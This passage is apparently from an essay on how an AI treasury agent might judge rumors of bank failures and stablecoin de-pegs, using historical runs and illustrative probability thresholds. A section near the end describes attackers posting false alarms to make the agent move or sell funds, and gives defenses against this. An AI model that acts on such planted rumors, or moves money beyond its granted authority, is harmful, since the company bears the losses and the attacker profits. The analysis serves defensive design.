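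The company's agent can now replace its invented 10%. Suppose it estimates a 30% chance that the message will start a run (again illustrative). If sound banks never fail in such runs, the total chance of failure stays at 5.7%. If 15% of them do, it rises to 5.7% + 94.3% × 30% × 15%, or about 10%. In either case, most of the danger comes from the chance that the bank was already in trouble, so the agent will usually learn more from the bank's accounts than from guessing the mood of people in the chat.

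### Timing and cost

Even if panic seldom causes a healthy bank to fail, it can determine when an insolvent one does. An insolvent bank can stay open for a long time if its depositors don't ask for their money. In June 2008, Senator Charles Schumer published a letter questioning whether the mortgage lender IndyMac could survive. Customers withdrew more than $1 billion, and regulators closed the bank on July 11. IndyMac had made many bad loans and might well have failed anyway, but a depositor who had planned to move her money in August missed the chance to do so before the bank closed.

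Correia and colleagues accept that runs can affect the timing and cost of a failure. At banks that survived a run, deposits and loans each shrank by about 7% of the bank's earlier assets, and the contraction lasted more than four years, although the effects on strong banks were small.

A company may be unable to make payroll even if its bank survives a run. More than half of the runs on national banks led to a suspension, in which the bank closed its doors, and nearly 40% led to one on the first day. Some banks reopened after an examination showed they were solvent. Across the full set of runs, 28% of those that didn't end in failure involved a temporary suspension. When the agent estimates what the company could lose by waiting, it therefore has to count a freeze at a sound bank as well as a failure.

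It is uncertain how far these historical survival rates apply today, because depositors can now withdraw money faster. Banks in 1907 could bring in truckloads of cash, pay it out slowly over a counter and ask the city's other banks for help. The IMF's *Containing Technology-Driven Bank Runs* (2024) warns that digital withdrawals can happen too fast for such measures to work. Central bank loans and deposit insurance make banks more likely to survive, although insurance doesn't cover the company's $500,000.

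### What people say they would do

Researchers can't plant a false rumor about a real bank, so they ask people about imaginary ones. In 2025, the research company Say No to Disinfo and the communications firm Fenimore Harper showed UK bank customers AI-generated posts about unsafe deposits. Tech Monitor reports that of the 500 people polled, 33.6% said they were extremely likely to move their money and 27.2% somewhat likely.

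They combined these answers with the cost of adverts, the number of people who would see them and the average UK customer's deposits, and estimated that £10 of social media advertising could move up to £1 million in deposits. They projected that 1,000 adverts would lead at least 405 people to move their money. This figure follows from assuming that 80% of the "extremely likely" group and half of the "somewhat likely" group would do as they said.

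Both assumptions are generous. Someone who has just read a post for a survey has paid more attention to it than someone who scrolls past it, and saying "likely" takes less effort than opening an account elsewhere. If £10 pays for 1,000 views and 40% of viewers move money, the estimate implies that they move about £2,500 each. If only 1% moved that much, the total would be £25,000. These figures are illustrative. The survey is reasonable evidence that AI-made posts can worry people, but weak evidence of how much money would leave a bank.

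Kazinnik's *Bank Run, Interrupted* examines which replies from a bank might keep depositors from leaving. Kazinnik gave a language model personas that varied by age, gender, income and education. Each simulated depositor had some uninsured money, heard about a run on another local bank and saw a viral post urging everyone to get their cash out. Each then saw one of several follow-ups and decided whether to withdraw.

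To check the simulation, Kazinnik gave 1,200 people in the United States one of eight versions of the same scenario in March 2025. The online appendix to *Bank Run, Interrupted* gives the wording. One group saw only the post. Other groups also met a friend who had withdrawn money, received a formal email or a brief personal text from the bank, or read a headline in which the president or the head of the Federal Reserve called the banks strong. Another group saw a Federal Reserve tweet about the damage from bank runs in the Great Depression, and a control group read a headline about mild November weather.

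After comparing the model's answers with people's, Kazinnik used the model to test many more messages than a survey could feasibly cover. Direct, personal messages from the bank worked well if they gave strong reassurance and explicitly addressed whether the bank would survive. Kazinnik also simulated a network of 600 depositors, each able to see the actions of about eight neighbors, to trace how withdrawals might spread under different messages.

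The human survey makes this more credible than a simulation alone, but both measured intentions rather than behavior. The survey also covered only the eight original versions, so the success of messages that only the model rated could partly reflect the model's tendencies. The network results also depend on assumptions, such as how strongly each depositor responds to her neighbors.

Reassurance has sometimes failed completely in real runs. Depositors began running on the British bank Northern Rock in September 2007 after the Bank of England said it would support the bank. Chakravarty and colleagues quote *The Economist*'s report that the finance minister's attempts to calm savers made the lines longer. The run stopped when he guaranteed all existing deposits. A guarantee gives the agent a reason to stay because it reduces what the company could lose, but a well-written email doesn't, since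 a failing bank can send one too.

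## Stablecoin de-pegs and false market headlines

If the company held the $500,000 in a stablecoin instead of a bank account, its agent would be less likely to lose access to the money, because a token's holder can nearly always sell to somebody. But the buyer may pay much less than a dollar per token, so a sale made because of a false rumor can cost far more than an unnecessary bank transfer.

*Stablecoins and (Non)Crypto Shocks* (2026), a post on the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's Liberty Street Economics blog, puts the total value of dollar stablecoins at about $308 billion. Tether's USDT and Circle's USDC make up more than 80% of that.

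### How a token stays at a dollar

The issuer of a typical stablecoin creates a token for each dollar it receives, keeps the dollar in reserve, and destroys the token when it pays the dollar back. Usually only approved customers, such as trading firms, can redeem tokens from the issuer for a full dollar. Everyone else trades on exchanges, where the price can move away from a dollar.

Trading firms keep the exchange price close to a dollar through arbitrage, profiting from a difference between two prices for the same thing. If the token falls to 99 cents, a firm can buy a million of them for $990,000, redeem them for $1 million and keep $10,000. Its buying pushes the price back up. If the token rises above a dollar, the firm can buy new tokens from the issuer for a dollar each and sell them at the higher price.

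Arbitrage works only while firms expect the issuer to redeem coins promptly and in full. Once redemption stops, a firm that buys at 99 cents is betting that the reserves will cover the coin. Ledger Insights' *USDC depeg event* notes that redemption procedures differ even between similar coins, and that easier access to redemption could change how a de-peg unfolds.

The assets behind the tokens differ too. USDC's reserves are mainly cash and short-term US government securities. In December 2025, nearly 24% of USDT's reserves were corporate bonds, gold, Bitcoin, secured loans and "other investments". The issuer of a third coin, Dai, lends it to people who pledge cryptocurrency typically worth about 150% of the loan.

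TerraUSD relied on a promise that anyone could swap one token for $1 worth of Luna, a cryptocurrency from the same company. A holder received 0.02 Luna per token when Luna traded at $50 and 2 Luna when it traded at 50 cents. As Luna's price fell, each swap therefore created more Luna, which pushed the price down further.

### Why a de-peg is not quite a bank run

A bank can stop a run, at least for a while, by closing. A stablecoin issuer can suspend redemptions, but exchanges keep trading the token through nights and weekends. Token holders also usually have no deposit insurance.

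Depositors also can't see how many others have withdrawn, whereas every stablecoin holder can see the coin's price and knows that the others can too. A falling price is therefore public information, and Morris and Shin showed that people have reason to give such information extra weight.

A mistaken exit also costs more from a stablecoin than from a bank. If the company wires $500,000 out of a sound bank, it has gone to some trouble but still has the money, minus a fee. If it sells $500,000 of a sound stablecoin at 90 cents, it loses $50,000, and the buyer gets that gain when the price recovers.

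### TerraUSD: a true alarm

*Anatomy of a Run*, by Liu, Makarov and Schoar, reconstructs TerraUSD's collapse in May 2022 from its blockchain, the public ledger that records every transaction. Most of the tokens were deposited in Anchor, a lending program that paid about 19.5% a year. Anchor's borrowers paid far too little interest to cover that, and by April the subsidy that made up the difference had reached $6 million a day.

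On May 7, two large holders withdrew about 375 million TerraUSD from Anchor, and other large holders followed. On one exchange, the coin briefly traded 2.5% below a dollar. Terraform Labs, the company behind the coin, and an affiliated foundation spent about $2.5 billion to defend the price. It stayed near a dollar until the evening of May 9, then dropped to 75 cents. By the end of May 13, it was below 20 cents.

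Leaving early saved a lot of money. Accounts with more than $10 million lost 26% on average, while the smallest lost 76%. Some small holders bought more on May 9 or 10, when the price seemed to be settling below a dollar. Everyone could look up the transactions, but large and experienced traders acted on them first.

Holders could see that Anchor's reserve was shrinking and that the total value of Luna was approaching the amount of TerraUSD it was supposed to support. The two became equal on the evening the price broke. Liu and colleagues don't claim that the run was inevitable.

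### USDC: a real exposure and a full recovery

When Silicon Valley Bank failed on the morning of Friday, March 10, 2023, people knew that Circle kept some of USDC's reserves there, but not how much, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *USDC loses peg to the dollar*. At about 10 p.m. Circle disclosed that it had $3.3 billion stuck at the bank, around 8% of the reserves.

*In the Shadow of Bank Runs* (Du, Sonawane and Watsky, 2025) follows the next three days hour by hour. Redemptions jumped after the bank closed and peaked shortly before Circle's announcement. Circle then largely stopped redeeming for the weekend, citing banking hours, and USDC fell as low as 86 cents. Circle's promise to cover any shortfall supported the price but didn't restore it. The price recovered sharply on Sunday evening, when the US government guaranteed all the bank's deposits, and returned to a dollar on Monday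 once Circle resumed redemptions.

Even if Circle had lost every cent at the bank, it would still have had about 92 cents in reserve for each token. The price may have fallen below that because, as in Diamond's bank, holders who redeem first at a full dollar leave less for the rest. If holders had redeemed 43% of the tokens this way, 49 cents would have remained for every 57 cents of tokens, or 86 cents on the dollar. This example is illustrative, and nobody knows whether traders reasoned this way. They may also have feared for Circle's other banks, one of which, Signature Bank, failed that weekend.

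Dai fell too, although it had more than enough collateral. Its issuer, MakerDAO, ran an automated facility that exchanged USDC for Dai one for one. Traders who couldn't redeem USDC put about a billion of it into the facility on each of two days, which pulled Dai's price down to USDC's. MakerDAO's members voted within about two hours to tighten the limits, but their rules delayed the change by 48 hours, and most of the turmoil had passed by then. An agent that took Dai's falling price as evidence of bad loans would have misread it. The Federal Reserve (2026) warns more generally that when several firms each operate part of a stablecoin, people may struggle to identify where a problem started.

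### FDUSD: an accusation and a lawsuit about another coin

On April 2, 2025, Justin Sun, founder of the Tron blockchain, posted that First Digital, the issuer of FDUSD, was "effectively insolvent" and could not meet redemptions. FDUSD fell to 91 cents. Blockworks' *Justin Sun’s allegations of FDUSD insolvency cause 9% depeg*, written the next day, reports that the peg had recovered but the coin had lost about $200 million of its $2.5 billion market value.

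Checking the accusation would have turned up a real dispute. The Block's *FDUSD stablecoin depegs 9% after Justin Sun raises concerns* (2025) describes a lawsuit by Techteryx, which owns a different stablecoin, TrueUSD, over nearly half a billion dollars of TrueUSD's reserves that had gone into hard-to-sell investments. First Digital denies diverting the money and says it followed instructions from Techteryx or its representatives, as cryptonewz.pages.dev (2025) reports. Without deciding who is liable, DIFC Courts (2025) in Dubai reissued an order in October 2025 freezing up to $456 million of a defendant's assets while the case continues in Hong Kong.

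The lawsuit made the accusation more plausible but didn't show that FDUSD's own reserves were missing. A large claim against a company can threaten its solvency, but the quick recovery suggests most traders didn't expect FDUSD to fail.

The table compares what would have happened to $500,000 of each coin. The amounts are illustrative and leave out fees. For FDUSD, "early" assumes a sale at 99 cents.

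| | TerraUSD | USDC | FDUSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the claim true? | Yes, the system was unsustainable | Yes, 8% of reserves were stuck | Nobody has established it |
| What could holders check? | Withdrawals, subsidies, the value of Luna | On Friday, only that some reserves were at the bank | The lawsuit over TrueUSD |
| Loss from leaving early | $12,500 (sold at 97.5 cents on May 7) | None (redeemed at par on Friday) | $5,000 |
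| Loss from selling after the price broke | $125,000 (at 75 cents) | $70,000 (at 86 cents) | $45,000 (at 91 cents) |
| Loss from holding | Over $400,000 by May 13 | None by Monday | Almost none by the next day |

Selling before the coin lost its peg cost little in all three cases. After that, selling was still better than holding for TerraUSD, but not for the other two. USDC holders got their money back after the government's rescue, so their recovery doesn't show that they judged correctly.

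### November 2026: one coin, two prices

The most prominent de-peg of late 2026 involved USD1, the stablecoin of World Liberty Financial, a company linked to President Trump's family. *Why Did WLFI Crash?* (Stone, 2026) reports that WLFI, a separate token from the same company, lost more than half its value in under 90 minutes on the night of November 27. USD1 briefly fell to 94 cents before recovering to about a dollar. World Liberty blamed the exchange Binance, which said it was reviewing the trades. *Trump-backed World Liberty Financial's crypto token continues to slide Monday* (CBS News, 2026) adds that World Liberty said it had sold some of its crypto holdings to pay down debt.

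The low of 94 cents came from Binance, where Crypto With Block's *WLFI Crashes 50%, USD1 Dips Below $1* (2026) says traders were pricing USD1 in USDT. On Coinbase, USD1 fell only to 99.67 cents, according to 01 Capital's *WLFI Stress Exposes USD1 Liquidity Deficits as Stablecoin Supply Contracts* (2026). An agent watching only Binance would have seen a 6% loss, compared with a third of a percent on Coinbase. Even a brief dip matters to a company that has to pay its staff that day. PYMNTS's *USD1’s Slide to 94 Cents Shows What Stablecoins Can Cost Corporate Treasurers* (2026) suggests that treasurers may need to hold extra cash against such swings, which would offset some of the savings from stablecoins.

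A few days earlier, depositors in stUSDS, a pool linked to the stablecoin USDS, had found their withdrawals frozen. Iqbal (2026) explains in *USDS peg holds as Sky stUSDS withdrawals stall* that USDS itself held its peg because the pool's depositors bore the risk. A chat message that "USDS withdrawals are frozen" would have confused the pool with the stablecoin, so an agent has to establish which product a rumor concerns before checking it.

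How often a de-peg ends in collapse depends heavily on the type of coin. *When the Peg Breaks* (Moroño Moreno, 2026) counted 85 episodes between 2017 and 2025 in which one of six major stablecoins strayed more than 2% from its peg, but only one of the six coins, TerraUSD, collapsed. Webacy, a company that sells monitoring tools, followed six de-pegs among smaller coins in 2026, and only one recovered. Webacy has a commercial reason to choose frightening examples, but its explanation that the coin recovered because it had real outside assets behind it is sensible.

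### Six minutes in 2013 and half an hour in 2025

At 1:07 p.m. on April 23, 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report two explosions at the White House and an injury to President Obama. The Dow Jones index began to fall at 1:08 and dropped about 1%, from 14,697 to 14,549. It steadied at 1:10 and had recovered almost completely by 1:13. These times come from *Syrian hackers claim AP hack that tipped stock market by $136 billion* (2024). KQED cites an estimate that the fall briefly erased $136.5 billion from the value of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies.

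As an illustration, an agent that sold $500,000 of shares at the bottom and bought them back three minutes later would have lost about $5,000. It would have had only about two minutes to sell before the fall ended.

The second false headline sent prices up. On the morning of April 7, 2025, with shares falling because of President Trump's new tariffs, a Fox News host asked the economic adviser Kevin Hassett whether Trump would consider a 90-day pause. Hassett answered that the president would decide what the president would decide. Czopek (2025), in *Trump official didn’t confirm a tariff pause, but markets rallied*, traced what happened next:

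- At 10:09, the market started to rise.
- At 10:11, an X account with nearly 700 followers posted that, according to Hassett, Trump was considering a pause for every country except China.
- At 10:13, an account called Walter Bloomberg, with 850,000 followers and no connection to Bloomberg News, posted the same claim.
- Soon afterwards the television channel CNBC repeated it, and the news agency Reuters published a story that credited CNBC.
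- At 10:33, CNBC reported that the White House called the claim "fake news".

The S&P 500 rose more than 7% and then gave back nearly all of it, according to Roberts (2025), in *False report of Trump considering a 90-day tariff pause*. AP's *Bogus report on tariff pause briefly lifted markets* (2025) puts the length of the confusion at less than half an hour. A company that put $500,000 into shares at the top would have been down about $33,000 once the whole gain disappeared. A company that already held $500,000 of shares and did nothing would have lost about $1,000 that day, since Axios' *Markets lurch on false Trump tariff pause report* (2025) reports a closing loss of 0.2%. (These sums are illustrative too.)

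### When a price move confirms nothing

The owner of the Walter Bloomberg account told *The Wall Street Journal* that the headline had to be credible "given the market movement", but the market was moving because traders had seen the same headline. The smaller account later said that it had only repeated what the market was reacting to, and that trading desks had begun sending out the headline at 10:09. Traders, both accounts, CNBC and Reuters were all passing on one claim, and Czopek could not find its origin.

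The price rose two minutes before the first known post, so an agent could easily have mistaken it for independent evidence.

The same mistake is possible with a stablecoin. Suppose an agent reads a public accusation against an issuer and puts the chance of failure at 5.7%. The price then falls by more than 5%. If that happens after such an accusation to 95% of failing coins and 60% of sound ones, the likelihood ratio is about 1.6, and the chance of failure rises to 8.7%. But if nobody had accused the issuer, a similar fall might occur for 30% of failing coins and only 0.5% of sound ones, a ratio of 60. An agent that used 60 after an accusation would put the chance of failure at 78%. (All of these figures are illustrative.)

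The size of the fall still contains useful information, because it reflects how seriously traders take the claim. If a failed coin would be worth 20 cents and a sound one a dollar, a price of 91 cents corresponds to a chance of failure of about 11%:

0.20 × *q* + 1.00 × (1 − *q*) = 0.91, so *q* = 0.09 / 0.80 ≈ 11%

An agent that puts the chance at 8.7% values the token at about 93 cents, so selling at 91 would lose money on average. It should sell at that price only if it has reason to think the risk is higher than traders believe, or if the company couldn't survive the larger loss. The 11% already includes the accusation, so an agent that starts from 11% shouldn't count the accusation again. The formula assumes that the price reflects only the risk of failure, but redemption delays or a shortage of buyers on one exchange may also lower the price.

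A recovering price can also mislead. TerraUSD fell below 92 cents in May 2021 and then returned to a dollar. According to the Justice Department's *Crypto-Enabled Fraudster Sentenced For Orchestrating $40 Billion Fraud*, its founder, Do Kwon, had arranged for a trading firm to buy large amounts of the coin, though he credited the coin's design for the recovery. Liu and colleagues found that older accounts lost more in 2022, perhaps because their owners had seen the first recovery and trusted the coin more.

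### What an agent can check in a few minutes

**Reserve statements** list an issuer's assets on a past date. They can show that an issuer holds risky assets or relies on a bank that has just failed. But last month's statement doesn't establish where the money is today, and a total for "cash" may not break it down by bank. The issuer's own finances also matter if it has promised to cover losses. Circle's equity at the end of 2023 was $0.34 billion, according to a later filing, about a tenth of the amount that had been stuck at Silicon Valley Bank. In March 2023 Circle was private and did not have to publish its equity.

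The agent can also check whether the issuer is redeeming tokens, or redeem a small amount if the company has that right. A successful redemption is good evidence against a claim that redemptions have stopped. It doesn't show that the issuer could pay everyone, since Circle was still paying on the Friday afternoon when it already couldn't access $3.3 billion of its reserves. A pause is also ambiguous. Circle's weekend pause reflected both banking hours and the crisis, and an exchange may suspend conversions into dollars while the issuer is still redeeming tokens.

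**On-chain balances**, the amounts recorded on the blockchain, let the agent see how many tokens exist, whether large holders are leaving, and what collateral supports a coin such as Dai. They can't confirm dollars in a bank account, which are not on the blockchain, or show why somebody moved money. On May 7, 2022, Terraform Labs removed 150 million TerraUSD from a trading pool. The company had planned the withdrawal, which did not in itself hurt other holders, but heavy selling followed within minutes. Blockchain records can also be staged. Kwon and others copied transactions from a Korean payment app onto Terra's blockchain so that shoppers would appear to be using Terra.

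An agent can settle whether an organization has made a statement by checking more than one of the organization's official channels. In 2013, hackers posted a false message from the AP's real Twitter account. The message never appeared on the agency's news wire, according to DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic*, so anyone with access to the wire had immediate reason to doubt it. In the tariff case, the best check was the recording of Hassett's interview, which offered almost no support for the headline.

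An official statement is much easier to find than to verify. On May 9, 2022, the day TerraUSD lost its dollar peg, Kwon posted "Deploying more capital — steady lads", which Baker McKenzie's *The Rise and Fall of Do Kwon and the UST Stablecoin* (2025) describes as a symbol of denial. Even an honest denial can quickly become outdated. Two days after the White House dismissed the tariff rumor as fake news, Trump announced a 90-day delay of some tariffs for every country except China.

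## When a doubtful report justifies action, and who decides

An agent that waits until it is certain about a rumor may be too late to move the $500,000. It has to work out how likely failure must be to justify a transfer, and whether it may make that decision alone.

### A 5.7% chance can be enough

The agent can make two mistakes. If it moves the money and the bank is sound, the company pays a cost *c* for nothing. If it leaves the money and the bank fails, the company suffers a loss *L* that a timely transfer would have avoided, net of what the transfer itself would have cost. With a probability of failure *p*, the average costs are:

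expected cost of moving = (1 − *p*) × *c*

expected cost of staying = *p* × *L*

Setting the two equal and solving for *p* gives the action threshold, the probability above which moving costs less on average than staying:

action threshold = *c* / (*c* + *L*)

Suppose a needless transfer would cost the company $500 in fees, lost interest and an hour of staff time to redirect payments, while a failure would cost depositors a tenth of their uninsured money, or $50,000 for this company. The threshold is then 500 / 50,500, or about 1%. These amounts are illustrative, as are the company's other costs and probabilities below.

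After the first message, the chance that the bank is failing is 5.7%. At that probability, leaving the money there costs about $2,830 on average, and moving it costs about $470. The agent should favor moving it, even though the transfer will prove unnecessary in 17 out of 18 such cases.

Suppose the company had instead kept $250,000 at each of three banks. Insurance would cover all $750,000, and the failure of one bank would cost the company perhaps $100 in delay. The threshold would be 500 / 600, or about 83%. The same rumor wouldn't justify acting, even if a careless agent counted a copied post as a second report and arrived at 78%.

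| Situation | Cost of a needless move | Loss avoided | Action threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 uninsured, depositors lose a tenth | $500 | $50,000 | 1% |
| The same, but the transfer makes the company miss a payroll | $5,000 | $50,000 | 9% |
| The same as the first row, but depositors lose 71% | $500 | $355,000 | 0.14% |
| Everything insured | $500 | $100 | 83% |
| $500,000 of a stablecoin that trades at 90 cents and would fall to 20 | $50,000 | $350,000 | 12.5% |

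The 71% in the third row is what depositors lost at the bank in Clovis, New Mexico, in 1924. With losses that large, the threshold for acting is barely above the 0.1% chance of failure that existed before anybody posted anything. A company in that position should probably reduce its uninsured balance before a panic instead of leaving the problem to an agent during one.

The agent should act when the odds of failure exceed *c* / *L*. Starting from odds of 1 to 999, it needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 10 to act for the company with $500,000 uninsured. For the fully insured company, it needs a ratio of about 5,000, which a group chat is unlikely to provide. So a company's exposure can matter more than whether the rumor is true, and it is much easier to check, because the agent can look up the company's balances and the insurance limit in seconds.

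The loss is harder to estimate than the cost of moving. Silicon Valley Bank's uninsured depositors lost nothing because the government rescued them. A transfer may also come too late, particularly when the rumor is that the bank has already stopped paying. If the government rescues depositors in half of all failures, and half of all transfers out of a failing bank arrive too late, a transfer avoids only $12,500 on average and the threshold rises to about 3.8%, still below 5.7% but no longer by much. However, the formula treats every dollar alike. If a company would go bankrupt without the $500,000, losing access to it would do more harm than the dollar amount suggests, so the threshold should be lower.

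### What an hour of checking is worth

The agent can also check first and decide afterwards. Imagine a check that takes an hour and always gives the right answer. If the bank is sound, the company saves the $500. If the bank is failing, the agent moves the money an hour later, and the company loses only if the bank closes during that hour. Call the chance of this, given that the bank is failing, *h*. Waiting is better when:

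*p* × *h* × *L* < (1 − *p*) × *c*

Dividing both sides by *p* × *L* gives the highest *h* at which the company should wait:

*h* = (999 / 60) × (500 / 50,000) ≈ 17%

If the bank is going to fail this week and is equally likely to close in any of 40 business hours, *h* is 2.5%. Checking then costs about $70 on average, compared with $470 for moving at once. The historical record suggests a higher *h*. Nearly 40% of the runs on US national banks between 1863 and 1934 led to a suspension on the first day, which would be about 5% an hour if the suspensions were spread evenly over eight hours. At that rate there is still time to check, but there might not be in the runs that Barr fears, where agents empty a bank within minutes.

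The stronger the evidence of failure, the less time the agent has to check it. After the supplier's bookkeeper reported a returned wire, the chance of failure was 38%. At that level, the company should wait for the perfect check only if *h* is below 1.7%, so even the 2.5% risk is too high. Here the agent should investigate the weak warning and act on the serious one, even though it may seem natural to investigate a serious warning for longer.

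How long a check delays a transfer also depends on the time of day. If the bank sends no wires after 5 p.m., an hour-long check that starts at 4:30 delays the transfer until the next morning, or until Monday if it is Friday.

Real checks are imperfect, and a reassuring result may be too weak to change the decision. To bring the company from 5.7% down to its 1% threshold, a result needs a likelihood ratio below about 1/6. In other words, the agent must be at least six times as likely to see it at a sound bank as at a failing one. Most of the reassurance that an agent can collect falls short of this:

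| Reassuring result | Likelihood ratio | Chance of failure afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A test payment goes through | 0.81 | 4.6% |
| The bank denies the rumor | 0.67 | 3.8% |
| Five hours pass without confirmation | 0.29 | 1.7% |
| A check that is right 90% of the time finds no problem | 0.11 | 0.7% |

The first three results use the figures already given for this bank. None of them would justify leaving the money where it is, so an agent that delays a transfer just to wait for a denial gains nothing from the delay. (A successful test payment is still useful, because it shows that a transfer would probably go through.)

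The check in the last row can change the decision, but it wrongly clears 10% of failing banks, which costs about $280 on average, and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones, which costs about $50. The total of $330 is less than the $470 cost of moving at once, but the difference is small, so the company should wait an hour for this check only if *h* is below 5.5%. For a perfect check, the limit is 17%.

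The bank's published accounts are often the most useful thing to check, and the agent can read them in a few minutes or keep them on file. If they show that the bank is among the strongest, with a prior chance of failure of 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the same message raises that chance to only 0.6%, and the agent can leave the money there. At a bank with heavy losses, the message already means a 38% chance of failure, so the agent has little reason to look further.

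### Steps short of a full transfer

An agent that may not move the money, or isn't sure that it should, still has several things it can do.

**Alerting the treasurer** is worthwhile at a much lower probability of failure than making a transfer. If an interruption costs the company $50 and gives it an even chance of getting the money out in time, the alert pays for itself once the chance of failure exceeds 0.2%. But if the agent follows fifty chats and reports everything above that level, the treasurer may stop reading its alerts. A useful alert briefly gives the claim, its origin, the number of separate sources, the uninsured amount, the agent's estimate and the deadline for the treasurer's answer.

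Preparing a transfer means filling in the amount and the receiving account, checking the account details, and leaving only the approval to the treasurer. If the treasurer says no, almost nothing is lost. If the treasurer says yes, the money leaves in a minute instead of an hour, so there is less time for the bank to close first. A business may need days to open a receiving account, so the company should open one before there is any rumor.

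**Moving only the uninsured part** gets nearly all of the benefit. The $250,000 that stays is in the same position as a fully insured company's deposits, so moving it too would make sense only if failure were very likely. The money that stays can also cover Friday's payroll, which keeps the cost of a needless move near $500 instead of $5,000. If the whole $500,000 goes to one new bank, half of it will be uninsured there, but splitting it equally between two new banks would insure all of it.

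In this example, moving half of the uninsured $500,000 is worse than moving all of it. The fixed cost is still $500, and $250,000 remains exposed. At a 5.7% chance of failure, moving half costs about $1,890 on average, almost four times as much as moving the full amount. It is mainly useful when a daily limit prevents the agent from sending more.

Setting a trigger means deciding now what would justify a transfer later. "Move the money if an ordinary payment is more than an hour late" or "if trading in the bank's shares stops" might still leave time to act. "Move it if the bank freezes withdrawals" is useless because the bank has already stopped paying by then. A late payment or a trading halt isn't conclusive, so the agent has to check beforehand how often each one happens at sound banks, especially while a rumor is circulating.

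These steps also differ in how easily the company can undo them. If the company moves money to its own account at another bank, it can send the money back a week later and lose little more than the fees. Money wired to the wrong account may be impossible to recover. Some business loans require the borrower to keep its deposits with the lender, so a withdrawal could breach the loan agreement even if the company returns the money the next day. Selling a stablecoin at 90 cents makes the loss final immediately.

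A company that leaves its money in a failing bank can change its mind only while the bank still allows withdrawals. A cautious agent should therefore compare what the company will still be able to do an hour after each choice. By that test, a prepared transfer to an account the company already owns is often safer than doing nothing, but selling a token during a panic is not.

### Setting off an agent with a false post

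A 1% threshold is easy to exploit because anyone who knows about it can make the agent move $500,000 by posting one alarming sentence.

In the bank example, a single hoax does little damage, but a few more each year can outweigh the benefit of acting on messages. Suppose the weekly figures for this bank hold all year: a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure each week, with a message in 60% of the weeks when the bank is failing and 1% of the others. An agent that acts on every such message saves the company about $1,560 a year in expected losses and spends about $260 on needless transfers, for a net benefit of $1,300. Three extra hoaxes a year at $500 each would cost $1,500, which is more than that benefit.

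An agent that kept good records would notice the hoaxes. Once such messages appear about sound banks in more than 6% of weeks, the likelihood ratio falls below 10 and a message alone no longer reaches the threshold. But the attacker has then made the agent ignore true messages too. A company that has never been a target has no record of hoaxes, so its agent has to consider in advance who would gain from a false post.

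Several people might profit from spreading a false rumor. Someone who has bet on a fall in the bank's share price gains if enough depositors leave. If a company's agent sells $500,000 of a sound stablecoin at 90 cents on the dollar, the company loses $50,000, which an attacker can gain by buying the coins. A thief can also offer a "safe" account to move the money into, which is an old trick of telephone fraud.

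The company can take away the thief's profit by letting the agent send money only to accounts the company already owns. It can also require at least one piece of evidence that is hard for an outsider to produce, such as a problem with the company's own payments or a notice on a regulator's website. More posts repeating the rumor don't qualify, since one person can write many of them. Keeping the agent's threshold for acting secret helps a little, because outsiders can't see transfers between banks. But they can watch the company's tokens move on a blockchain and learn from a few trials what makes the agent sell.

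A careful attacker will pick a bank that already looks weak, so that the agent's check of the accounts seems to confirm the rumor. The accusation against the stablecoin issuer First Digital was persuasive partly because of a real lawsuit in the background. Such manipulation is the hardest to detect, but at a weak bank it also does the company the least harm, because the company already had good reason to reduce its exposure there.

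### Is "never act on unverified claims" too strict?

A developer might avoid having to decide when a doubtful report justifies action by forbidding the agent to act on any claim that nobody has verified. This rule is easy to state and test, and it means people gain nothing by posting false claims to influence the agent.

A rule to act only on verified reports would usually keep the agent's money in a failing bank until too late, because official confirmation that a bank can't pay tends to arrive when it stops paying. In the example, staying costs an average of $2,830 and avoids a $470 expense. The companies that left Silicon Valley Bank on the Thursday of its run had no official confirmation that it would fail, but they had its published losses and good reason to worry. The rule is also vague. "Verified" could mean that a newspaper has repeated the claim, and by that standard a false tariff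 headline would have been acceptable in April 2025. If "act" includes sending a message, the rule would also forbid the agent to warn its own treasurer.

Defenders of the rule can give three answers, which apply with different force to different transactions.

The danger of manipulation is generally a good reason for firm rules. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, describes their intended character and conduct. It mostly favors judgment over rules, but accepts that clear rules make sense when errors would do serious harm, when individual judgment may not be robust enough, or when a lack of firm commitments would give people an incentive to manipulate the model. An agent with a payment tool and an open group chat could meet all three conditions. A rule that limits where the money can go removes much of the incentive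 to manipulate the agent, while leaving it free to respond to a real warning.

Another answer is that the agent's probabilities may be wrong. At a threshold of 1%, it has to tell a 0.5% chance of failure from a 2% chance, and failures are so rare that one company's experience can't show whether it does this well. Errors also do more harm when the agent has many chances to act, because it acts on the rumors whose danger it overestimates. Suppose it looks at fifty rumors that each warrant an estimate of 0.5%, but mistakenly estimates 1.5% for five of them and moves the money each time. The company then spends about $2,500 to avoid expected losses of $1,250.

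For an ordinary bank transfer, this objection is weaker than it looks, because overestimating the danger wastes $500 while underestimating it may lose $50,000. For the stablecoin at 90 cents, a needless sale costs $50,000, so the objection has much more force. The agent should also doubt its figure for *c*, since it may not know about a loan agreement or a tax payment due tomorrow.

The most convincing answer is that the agent doesn't gain the authority to make a transfer just because the calculation shows it is in the company's interest. An employee who moved half a million dollars without permission would be in trouble even if the bank failed the next day. The treasurer might also know that the company is negotiating a loan with the bank, or might have spoken to its manager an hour ago. And the company will bear the loss if the transfer was a mistake, as Wells Fargo has told customers who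 use agents.

The rule is too strict about what an agent may believe, report or prepare, but roughly right as a default for moving money. A better rule would be that an unverified claim never gives the agent authority it didn't already have. The agent may act on a 5.7% chance if the company has told it to act at that probability. Otherwise, it should tell the treasurer what it has found and have the transfer ready.

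### Permission in advance and permission on the day

A company can give the agent permission in two ways. With a standing instruction, the treasurer decides months ahead what the agent may do in certain circumstances. The company can instead consent to a specific transfer when the need arises, as Barr recommends.

The agent can estimate the cost of waiting for consent in the same way as the cost of checking a report. Suppose the treasurer is in a meeting for two hours, and a failing bank would have a 10% chance of closing in that time. Waiting then costs the company about $280 on average, even if the treasurer knows nothing that the agent doesn't. Many companies would gladly pay that to keep the decision with a person. If the treasurer is on a ten-hour flight, waiting may cost several times more, and somebody else should be able to approve the action.

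Standing instructions avoid the delay but can go out of date. A treasurer who wrote "move our money if the bank looks shaky" in March, when the company had $300,000 there, may not want the agent to apply it to $750,000 in November. A good instruction leaves less to interpretation:

- It names the bank, the largest amount and the accounts that may receive the money.
- It states the evidence required, for example an estimate above 3% with support from at least two independent sources.
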